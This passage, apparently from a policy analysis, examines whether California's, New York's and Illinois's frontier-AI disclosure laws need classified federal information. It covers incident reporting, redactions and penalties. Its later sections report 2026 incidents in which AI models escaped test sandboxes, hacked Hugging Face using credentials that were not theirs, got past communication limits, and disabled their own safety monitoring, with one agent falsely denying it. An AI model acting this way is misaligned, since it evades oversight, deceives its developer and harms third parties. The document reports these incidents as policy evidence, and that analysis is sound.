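The government argued that disclosing the records could cause grave damage to national security. It also cited the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and protections for legal advice, presidential communications, and business information. It said the trusted partners' names came from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. This is easy to understand, since a company may not want competitors to know its customers, and a spy could use the list to find an organization with a powerful model and weak security. But it does not explain why the government must also hide the general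 criteria for choosing partners.

Critics have mainly objected that secret rules are easy to abuse. Deana El-Mallawany, a lawyer for Protect Democracy, told Marcus that secrecy creates "fertile ground for corruption" and for mistakes that more openness could prevent. The Center for American Progress pointed out that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other, though it did not claim that this had happened. Secrecy also affects independent testers. After the Hugging Face attack, they could not find out whether the federal review had looked for the kind of failure that caused it, so they could not tell which tests the government had left out.

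### Nuclear weapons

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, "Restricted Data" includes information about how to design, make or use nuclear weapons. It is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory or a student's notebook, until the government declassifies it. Zhang and Henderson's *AI "Born Secret"?* explains how this "born secret" rule might apply to AI. It describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public sources, and the government classified his work.

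The most important court case on the rule began in 1979, when the government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public information and interviews with scientists and government employees. The government conceded that the underlying facts were public but argued that presenting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. The judge reluctantly issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked publication while the case continued. The government dropped the case later that year after others published similar information, so no appeals court reviewed the judge's decision.

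A language model also combines scattered public facts into new explanations. Zhang and Henderson conclude that if a model produced instructions for a nuclear bomb, its developer might well be communicating Restricted Data. If the model is closed and a filter can stop it from revealing the information, perhaps only the outputs would be secret. If the model is open and anyone could extract the information, the weights themselves might be born secret, and the developer could not recall them after release. To convict the developer of a crime, prosecutors would also have to prove that it intended to harm the United States or had reason to believe someone would use the information to do so. Zhang and Henderson think a developer's public warnings about nuclear risk could help prove this.

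Nuclear weapons are the strongest case for exclusive federal control. The government had the important knowledge about them long before AI companies did. A tester can check a model's work on a cyberattack by seeing whether it gets into a practice network, but to check a bomb design, a state tester would need someone who already knew the right answer, which is secret. A tester who got a correct answer from the model might even come into possession of Restricted Data. Developers have the same difficulty. Anthropic dealt with it by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. In 2025, they announced a filter they had built together to detect dangerous conversations about nuclear topics.

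Federal law may also leave states no room to regulate nuclear information, because, as Zhang and Henderson note, the Atomic Energy Act has no clause preserving state laws on the subject. They raise this as a risk for provisions like SB 1047's on harm from nuclear weapons. The argument applies less clearly to a duty to publish a safety plan that contains no weapons information. It doesn't extend to biology or cybersecurity, because no comparable law makes information in those fields secret from the moment it is created.

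### Biological weapons

Much of the science that could help someone make a biological weapon is in ordinary journals, and developers have published a good deal about how well their models can use it. They report the results in system cards, which they release with new models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, described a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Zhang and Henderson recount that in October 2024 Anthropic publicly repeated a warning from the previous year about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and wrote that it was now "substantially closer to such risks".

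A trial like this is a capability evaluation, so it cannot show how many people are planning such an attack. Intelligence agencies classify much of what they know about that, though they make some conclusions public. The State Department, for instance, has openly accused Russia and North Korea of maintaining offensive biological weapons programs without publishing all the intelligence behind the accusation. A small group that has just begun to look for a pathogen is far less likely to appear in a public document, particularly during an investigation.

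There are exceptions to the general rule that capabilities are public and threats are secret. Companies leave details that would help an attacker out of their system cards, so a state official who reads one sees a model's test scores but not the questions. Federal scientists may also have classified records of how past weapons programs worked, which would help them write harder tests. Developers have some threat information too, because they can see when an account repeatedly asks how to grow or modify a dangerous virus. A federal agency might know that the person behind the account has been trying to buy laboratory equipment. The two facts together would be more alarming than either alone, and a state regulator would ordinarily know neither.

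The federal government's advantage in biology is therefore mostly that it knows more about people and their intentions. That knowledge matters most for costly rules, such as the expensive one in the worked example.

### Espionage and distillation

Knowing who might steal a model and how they would do it matters more for preventing theft than anything a capability evaluation could measure. A developer can protect its weights better if it knows whether to expect a criminal with a stolen password or a foreign intelligence service with an agent on the staff. Counterintelligence agencies have reason to keep such knowledge secret, because a spy who learned that they had identified him could disappear or change his methods.

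Federal agencies can still release a warning in unclassified form. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The companies could distill an American model by sending it a very large number of questions and collecting the answers, without obtaining its weights. Axios reported that senior officials had already become more outspoken about the practice in the weeks before the framework was completed.

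The advisory gave state officials the names of the companies and the method without requiring a clearance, but it was less useful for judging how much harm had resulted. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that one unnamed US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had been catching up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. A state official who had read only the advisory could not settle these disagreements. The agencies may have stronger evidence that they have not released.

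American developers probably knew about distillation before the federal government did, because they run the services that the Chinese companies were querying and can see the accounts, payments and unusual patterns of use. Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of distillation in February 2026, seven months before the advisory. Intelligence agencies can add evidence from outside the developer's systems, such as who paid for the accounts or whether a foreign government ordered the work. A state could ask the developers how much copying was going on, but it would have to ask the federal government whether Beijing had directed it, and might not get an answer.

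### Threats and capabilities

The gap between federal and state knowledge is widest on threats. In biology and espionage, most of the information states lack is about people, organizations and foreign governments, and developers can supply only what they see on their own services. In cybersecurity, agencies may also have intelligence about hackers, but Executive Order 14409 newly classifies a way of measuring capabilities. Developers have usually already measured those capabilities in their own way.

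Federal testing may still provide a better comparison between models. Each developer chooses the tasks it uses to test its own models, so a regulator who compares two companies' reports may not know whether one model is safer or was just given an easier test. The NSA can give every model it receives the same tasks. If it keeps the results classified, a company that learns its score cannot share it with a state official who lacks a clearance. The company is still free to share its own tests, so states could learn that a model can hack, but not how it compares with other models on the NSA's tasks.

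Nuclear weapons do not fit this division. Testing a model for nuclear capabilities requires technical knowledge, not intelligence about who is planning an attack, but most developers lack that knowledge too, so a state cannot get it by asking them. For biology and cybersecurity capabilities, a state can usually get the knowledge it needs from developers if its law requires them to answer.

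## What the state laws require and which duties depend on secrets

All three state laws require developers to answer questions about dangerous capabilities but let them decide how to measure those capabilities. New York and Illinois largely copied the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written shortly before the bill became law, explains that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures. The bill "simply requires developers to explain" whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

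Defenders of the laws argue that when a company chooses the tests, runs them and publishes the results, a state official has much less to calibrate than one who must decide whether a model is safe. But each law contains several duties, and some depend on secrets more than others. Telling them apart requires asking who supplies the information for each duty, what the state must then decide, and whether a classified fact could change that decision.

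### The duties one by one

| Duty | Who supplies the information | What the state must decide | Could a classified fact change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | Whether it covers ten required topics and whether the company follows it | Rarely, because the state does not decide whether the plan is good enough |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Whether the report is complete and on time | Rarely, except when a company redacts something for national security |
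| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers; members of the public may also report | Whether the event met the definition and whether the company met the deadline | Sometimes, if only an intelligence agency can connect the model to the harm |
| Summarize risks from internal use | Large developers | Whether a summary arrived on schedule | No, though it could make the summary more or less worrying |
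| Protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | The employee and the company | Whether the employee had reasonable cause for concern and suffered for raising it | Rarely, because an employee can be reasonable and mistaken |
| Undergo a yearly audit (Illinois, from 2028) | The developer, to a private auditor | Whether the audit took place and what to do about any failures | Rarely, because the auditor checks compliance with the law |
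| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk | The developer | Whether a statement was false and, if so, whether it was reasonable and in good faith | Yes, if secret evidence contradicts the company |

The safety framework is the most important of these documents. It must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it takes when a model crosses one, how it uses outside testers, and how it secures unreleased weights, among other topics. The company must then follow its framework. If a developer promised not to release any model that scores above 60 percent on its own test of virology skills, and then released one that scored 70, California's attorney general could establish the violation from the company's own documents. She would not need to know whether anyone was planning an attack or whether 60 percent was a sensible limit.

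This approach is weak because another company could set its limit at 95 percent and fully comply. With access to intelligence, the attorney general might conclude that the limit was reckless, but SB 53 gives her no power to reject it.

The transparency report is simpler and requires every frontier developer to publish seven basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say how involved outside evaluators were. Developers must publish the report by the time they release the model, but they don't need the state to approve it first.

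Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. A company may have a model writing code for its own systems months before customers can try it. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the developer set that other schedule itself, while the New York State Senate's text requires the state's agreement.

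California and Illinois protect employees whose work is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In California, an employee who sues must show that raising a concern contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Both states' laws require reasonable cause for concern. An employee's belief could be reasonable even if federal officials secretly knew that the danger was smaller than the employee thought. But state law cannot release anyone from a federal nondisclosure agreement, so an employee who learned a classified fact through government work could not pass it to the attorney general under these provisions.

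The ban on false statements depends more on secrets. Suppose a company, describing how it manages catastrophic risk, writes that no foreign government has obtained its weights, but the NSA knows that one has. If nobody has told the company, California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith probably protects it. If the NSA has given the company a classified warning, the company is lying, and the attorney general may be unable to prove that without the warning.

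New York and Illinois have a smaller version of this problem. Both require a large developer to file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it. An intelligence agency might know that one of those owners is a front for a foreign government, while the state sees only an unfamiliar company name. The state can still fine a developer $1,000 a day for not filing, or for filing a statement that the state can show is false.

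The audit duty is the largest difference between Illinois and the other two states (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have required audits, starting in 2030, according to the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns.

In Illinois, the auditor must be competent, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer cannot make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the rules on frameworks and transparency, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. An auditor can do this without estimating how many people want a biological weapon, so the audit may find that a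 company faithfully followed a weak plan.

### The judgments that SB 1047 required

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have given state officials a harder job. It would have required developers to take reasonable care and also barred them from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

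The developer would have applied these tests first, but the attorney general could have disagreed and sued for damages or a court order against the company. If a violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30 percent for a later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

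As with the release ban in the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, the decision about whether a risk was unreasonable could have depended on a classified report about who was trying to cause harm. The argument about state regulators' lack of access to classified information is strongest for this kind of rule.

SB 1047 would also have required developers to have cybersecurity protections "appropriate in light of the risks", including the risk from "advanced persistent threats". The bill used this term for skilled, well-resourced adversaries, usually exemplified by foreign intelligence services, who combine several methods of attack, typically to get into an organization's systems and stay there. An official might well have needed classified counterintelligence to judge whether a laboratory could keep such an adversary out. SB 53 instead requires a company to describe how it protects unreleased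 model weights and to follow that description.

Even so, much of SB 1047 could have worked without intelligence. The bill listed four considerations for judging reasonable care:

- the quality of the developer's safety plan
- how faithfully the developer followed it
- how the plan and its implementation compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risk of critical harm

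A court could have examined all four using company records and expert witnesses. In ordinary negligence law, care also depends on what the defendant knew or should have known, so a developer would not usually be careless for failing to act on a classified warning it never received. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk is more difficult, because it refers to the danger itself as well as the developer's conduct.

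The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to give the state some of the necessary expertise. One seat was for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and another was for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Members would have had to be independent and have no financial interest in the companies they regulated, but they would not have needed a security clearance. A retired weapons scientist on the board could have recognized a poor safety plan, but could not lawfully have revealed classified information from past work to explain why it was poor.

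### How California handles an incident

Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which SB 53 added, sets out the incident-reporting system. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents, and New York and Illinois use the same list:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
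- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Under SB 53, a spy could copy a model's weights without triggering a duty to report if nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would have covered a theft that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists limiting some incident categories to actual harm as one of the concessions lawmakers made on SB 53. As a result, state officials rarely have to judge espionage cases, but the state also learns less about thefts.

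If a foreign government used the stolen weights in an attack that killed people, the theft would become reportable. But an intelligence agency might be the only organization that could trace the attack to the stolen weights. The reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so the developer might never have to report.

The report has four fields: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Suppose that on March 1 a developer discovers that a model doing research inside the company has switched off its monitoring and hidden that it did so. If this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer has 15 days, until March 16, to report it. The developer can fill in every field from its own records and can file an amended report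 if it learns more.

The other two states require faster reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts California's 15 days with New York's 72 hours. New York's period begins when the company determines that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois also allows 72 hours. In the example, the company would have to report by about March 4. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a police force or public safety agency with jurisdiction, within 24 hours. This need not be the office that receives ordinary reports.

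Whether the model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" is partly a matter of judgment, and a classified capability evaluation might change that judgment. If the NSA had found that the model could break into power plant control systems, the model's evasion of monitoring would be more alarming than the developer had realized. But the developer's logs would still be the main evidence of what the model did.

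California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports that developers submit and may review those from the public. SB 53 does not authorize the office to order a company to change or withdraw a model. As worded, the need-to-know limit on reports about internal use could cover some incident reports, but not one about a model that only customers were using. The California Legislature exempted all incident reports from the public-records law because they might contain information that could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident".

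California's law lets the state share incident and whistleblower reports with other parts of government, but the sharing clause does not mention the summaries of internal-use risks. New York's clause lets the state share those summaries too. Before sending a report, California officials must "strongly consider" any risk to national security, among other things. Starting in January 2027, California must also publish a yearly summary of incidents that does not name companies and omits anything that would compromise national security.

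Without federal knowledge, deciding what to reveal is harder than deciding whether a company reported on time. A state official might see nothing dangerous in a sentence about a laboratory technique that a federal scientist would recognize from a past weapons program. But the law allows her to send the incident report to a federal agency, so she could ask the agency to read it before the state publishes its summary. The agency could advise her to remove the sentence without telling her the classified reason.

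### Redactions for national security

All three states let a developer redact information from a published framework or transparency report when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

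The rule applies to published documents, so it doesn't appear to let a company omit details from a confidential incident report. But federal secrecy rules would prevent the company from including classified information in a report that uncleared state employees would read. The company might have to submit an incomplete report and tell the state that it could not say more.

Under SB 53, the company first decides what to redact, and state officials have no express right to see the missing text. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety plan and audit report on request. For many redactions, the omission of that right from SB 53 matters more than officials' lack of security clearances.

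Suppose a company redacts two passages on national security grounds. One describes how its own testers got a model to produce a method for making a virus spread more easily. The other gives the result of a classified NSA test. The attorney general might obtain the first passage through her ordinary investigative powers or a lawsuit, though SB 53 does not set out a procedure. If she did, a university biologist without a clearance could help her judge whether the redaction was necessary. For the NSA result, she would need a federal official to confirm that it was classified, which the official could do without showing it to her.

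Illinois will have an additional check from 2028, because auditors will be able to see unredacted versions of everything a company publishes under the law. The company can require them to read the material on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. But the company only has to give the state a redacted version of the audit report. The emergency management agency and the attorney general can request access, but this is also subject to redactions. Another provision exempts unredacted audit reports held by those agencies from public-records requests, so legislators evidently thought the agencies might obtain one some other way.

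State law requires a company to show an auditor its trade secrets, but it cannot give the auditor access to classified information. If a company redacts a classified passage, only people with federal permission can check the redaction. A company with an embarrassing result therefore has some incentive to describe it as a national security matter. California's attorney general can seek a penalty for a published document that does not comply, but she may have little more than the company's own explanation to help her detect such abuse.

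### Federal rules and contracts

SB 53 allows a federal incident-reporting rule to replace California's own. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter and its purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and following the rule counts as complying with section 22757.13. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also violates California law. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal rule no longer qualifies.

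California does not require the federal rule to provide for any report to the state. New York requires a developer that complies through the federal rule to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the report to federal authorities. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require independent audits that are substantially equivalent to those in the Illinois act or stricter, but a developer that follows such a rule can satisfy the whole act, including the duty to publish a framework.

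The clause lets the federal government take over much of this work without preempting the states, but it works poorly when the federal rules are secret, because an official cannot reasonably find a document equivalent to state law without reading it. The federal framework for covered frontier models has not been released, and that alone would keep it from qualifying.

A different problem would arise if a public federal rule required companies to report incidents through a classified system. California could designate the rule and then receive no reports. In New York, a developer would be required to send the state copies of its reports but could not lawfully send them to uncleared staff. Federal officials would have to clear some of those staff or provide an unclassified version.

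SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a company told the attorney general that a classified contract forbade it to publish a test result, she could not check the claim unless federal officials let her see the contract or confirmed its terms. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity. If a federal agency used a model in a secret cyber operation that accidentally caused $2 billion of damage, the state might be unable to tell whether the exclusion applied.

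In each of these cases, the state will probably enforce its law too little, because it lacks the information to disprove the excuse a company uses to escape a duty. Opponents of state regulation usually warn about the opposite mistake, in which uninformed officials impose rules that are too strict.

### The agencies that receive the reports

In California, developers and members of the public submit frontier AI reports through an online portal. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to it from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Directly after the frontier AI reports, the page lists MS-ISAC, which passes cyber threat information to state and local governments. Cal OES also oversees the State Threat Assessment System, which includes the state's fusion centers, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).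 The governor's 2026–27 budget included 1,914 positions at Cal OES, although most of the office's money goes to grants and disaster funding.

This arrangement should make it easier to compare a company's report with other information about a threat. If a company reports that a model attacked a water utility, the person reading the report can ask colleagues whether other utilities have seen the same methods. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security also combines disaster response with security work. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, Representative Kimberly Du Buclet's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have had companies report incidents to the attorney general instead.

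New York moved away from the homeland security model. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have sent incident reports to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and the attorney general. Under the 2026 amendments, they go to the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, so it has experience getting security information from companies and enforcing rules against them, but it is a less obvious source of intelligence about foreign hackers or terrorists.

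New York's financial regulator can forward reports to other government bodies, including the homeland security division. Forwarding adds a step that could matter in an emergency, though the separate 24-hour duty to warn an appropriate authority reduces the problem. New York's choice makes more sense if the office's main job is to check that companies file full and accurate reports, and California's and Illinois's if it is to respond to an attack.

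None of the three states' laws requires the employees who read these reports to hold security clearances, and it is unknown whether any do. New York limits reports on internal use to personnel "authorized to know the information", but this limit, like the need-to-know limits in the other two states, is unrelated to clearances. Cal OES's page about the portal does not mention clearances. Some people elsewhere in a homeland security office may well have them, but the person reviewing an AI incident may not.

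### Risk judgments in the definitions

One objection is that even a disclosure law contains judgments about danger. Before any company files a report, legislators must set the thresholds for computing power, revenue and harm. If these thresholds are meant to reflect the size of the threat, legislators set them without seeing all the evidence.

The objection is correct, but intelligence would not have helped much with most of the numbers. The limit of 50 people is a decision about how serious an event must be to count as a catastrophe, and no secret report could show that 50 is better than 40. The revenue limit mainly separates companies that can easily afford to comply from those that cannot. It was $100 million in an earlier version of SB 53, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase to $500 million among the changes made to satisfy opponents.

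The computing threshold is closer to a factual claim, because legislators use it to predict which models might be dangerous. Public research and companies' own tests can show whether the prediction is accurate. California's Department of Technology must consider recent evidence in its yearly review of the definitions. It must also favor definitions that are simple, that let a company know before training whether the law will apply, and that outsiders can verify. The NSA's classified threshold for covered frontier models would meet the last two criteria poorly. The department must align its recommendations with a definition in federal law or regulation where this suits the purposes of SB 53, but the NSA's threshold comes from a process under an executive order.

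Secret information could still reveal that the laws cover the wrong models. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk. Suppose federal agencies learned that several groups seeking a pathogen were using the same small open model, trained with 10^25 operations. A capability evaluation might show what the model could do, but not that these groups had chosen it. The states would then have good reason to extend their laws to such models, but might not know it. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but does not require them to.

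Because the three laws share a threshold, they would all miss the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws similar enough to have created a de facto national standard, so a mistake would have effects beyond the three states. California could not correct it quickly because lawmakers removed a provision of SB 53 that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The legislature would have to make any change.

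New York's office has more freedom because it can adopt regulations to implement the law and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring more information after an incident. It would need better evidence about the threat to demand expensive new work from companies than it needs to collect the current reports. The statute does not expressly let the office change the computing threshold, but the office can recommend amendments in its annual report.

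A federal agency that knew about the small model could help without revealing its sources. California's Department of Technology must take account of advice from "governmental entities" in its yearly review. The federal agency could send the department an unclassified letter recommending that the state look at models below the threshold. The department could then examine the public evidence about what those models can do.

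## How state oversight worked without classified information in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's servers during testing, and California's law probably did not require OpenAI to tell the state. Two months earlier, New York's financial regulator had warned banks and insurers about the hacking abilities of frontier models. Both cases have enough public evidence to ask what information state officials lacked and whether secrecy was the reason.

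### The breach of Hugging Face

On July 16, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The system had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether customers' data had been accessed. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, but did not know which model had carried it out.

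During an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards deliberately switched off, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and stopped it. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and its investigators connected the models to the attack the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI notified Hugging Face and publicly disclosed the incident on July 21.

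More details came out over the next five weeks. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it added that this second model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face published its own 23-page report on what Fortune (2026) called "the first significant autonomous AI hack". In its full account on August 26, OpenAI said the prototype had driven most of the attack and had obtained limited private data. GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

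The August account also described earlier warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw models getting around restrictions on their communication and internet access. Security staff responded to a related problem on July 5, but the response's leaders did not realize how significant the earlier behavior was. The most useful early evidence was therefore unclassified and inside OpenAI.

### Why California's law did not require a report

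KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said OpenAI had no duty to report the breach because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED's account is right about most of the law, but one of the four kinds of critical safety incident requires no injury, and the law's exclusion for tests is narrower than KQED suggests.

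| Reportable event | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, causing death or injury | No. The models took data and credentials, and neither company reported an injury |
| A catastrophic risk that comes about and causes harm | No. A cyberattack without human oversight is a listed type, but neither company reported mass casualties or damage near $1 billion |
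| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but neither company reported an injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

California would have the better argument that the last category applies. OpenAI could respond that the models hacked during a test of their ability to hack. But the exclusion is for tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment. As KQED put it, the models "were not told to leave the building".

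California would still have to show deception. A model can get around a control without deceiving anyone. The models used credentials that were not theirs, which arguably deceives a computer system, but it is unclear whether that counts as deceiving the developer. California would also have to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot" would help show this, but OpenAI published it a month after KQED's article.

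The statute, whose wording lawmakers had narrowed to satisfy opponents, most likely did not require OpenAI to report. An official with a security clearance would still have been bound by that wording. Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work is not finished.

The result would probably have been the same under the New York and Illinois laws, because they use the same four categories, though neither was in force in July. If the breach had qualified, a report would have been due by July 23 under their 72-hour rule and by August 4 under California's 15-day rule, counting from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI made its public statement before both dates.

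A definition that covered serious evasion of a developer's controls, whether or not it involved deception or injury, could have made more difference. If OpenAI had been required to report what its team saw in late May to California within 15 days, the state would have learned of the behavior in the first half of June, about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The state could then have asked OpenAI questions, though it could not have ordered the company to stop testing.

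Such a definition would also cover minor events. OpenAI's review found that its models had got into a few outside accounts during other evaluations. Legislators would have to decide whether each of these should be reported, but they could base that decision on the companies' records and the number of staff available to read them.

California had other ways to examine the breach even under the existing law. Hugging Face, as a member of the public, could have used the state's reporting portal. The attorney general could compare OpenAI's August account with the company's published safety framework. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it is unclear whether these included state officials.

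### What intelligence could have added

A classified briefing would have been most useful between July 16 and July 20, when nobody had publicly identified the attacker. A state official who read Hugging Face's announcement might have wondered whether a foreign government was attacking American AI companies. An intelligence agency might have been able to tell her that the methods did not match those of any group it was tracking. She could then have concentrated on domestic explanations, including a developer's own tests. Once OpenAI had checked its records, she would have had little need for this help.

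Federal agencies might also have had classified information about what the models could do. A test result showing that the prototype could break into power plants, for example, would have strengthened the case that its behavior increased catastrophic risk. But there is no public evidence that the government had tested the prototype, and the voluntary federal framework for reviewing models was not ready until August. Even with such a result, California would have had to show that the model deceived OpenAI.

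The breach is weak evidence of how a state would handle a biological or espionage case. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken into its servers, and OpenAI could find the cause in its own logs. If a model had helped a terrorist group modify a virus, the developer might have seen only a series of questions from an unfamiliar account. Perhaps only investigators with classified information about the group would have understood what the questions were for.

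### Other incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

The day before it disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described a separate case in which it had paused a pre-release model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). KQED describes an Anthropic test in which a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. Mythos did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet.

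Both companies disclosed more cases over the next three months. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June, one of OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment.

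None of these incidents was clearly reportable to a state. The Mythos researcher had asked the model to break out. Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases, so they fit the deception category poorly. The Australian breach exposed a government system, but the prime minister said its direct effects were minor. The GitHub case would have required a report only if the model had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

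The strongest candidate is an incident that OpenAI described on October 20. Its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). This looks much more like deception than the Hugging Face attack does. Even so, OpenAI would have had to report it only if it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The company thought the behavior might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because California keeps these reports confidential.

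All of these cases are known because a company or a victim disclosed them. KQED observes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often companies have kept similar incidents to themselves. Federal officials with clearances have the same problem as state officials if a developer tells neither. A broader reporting duty would help more than access to classified files, if companies complied.

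### The April meeting about Mythos

Federal officials warned the largest banks about Mythos in a private meeting. On April 7, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of Citigroup, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Bank of America at the Treasury's headquarters. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that the officials wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems. JPMorgan's chief executive could not attend, but his bank was already among the companies with early access to Mythos.

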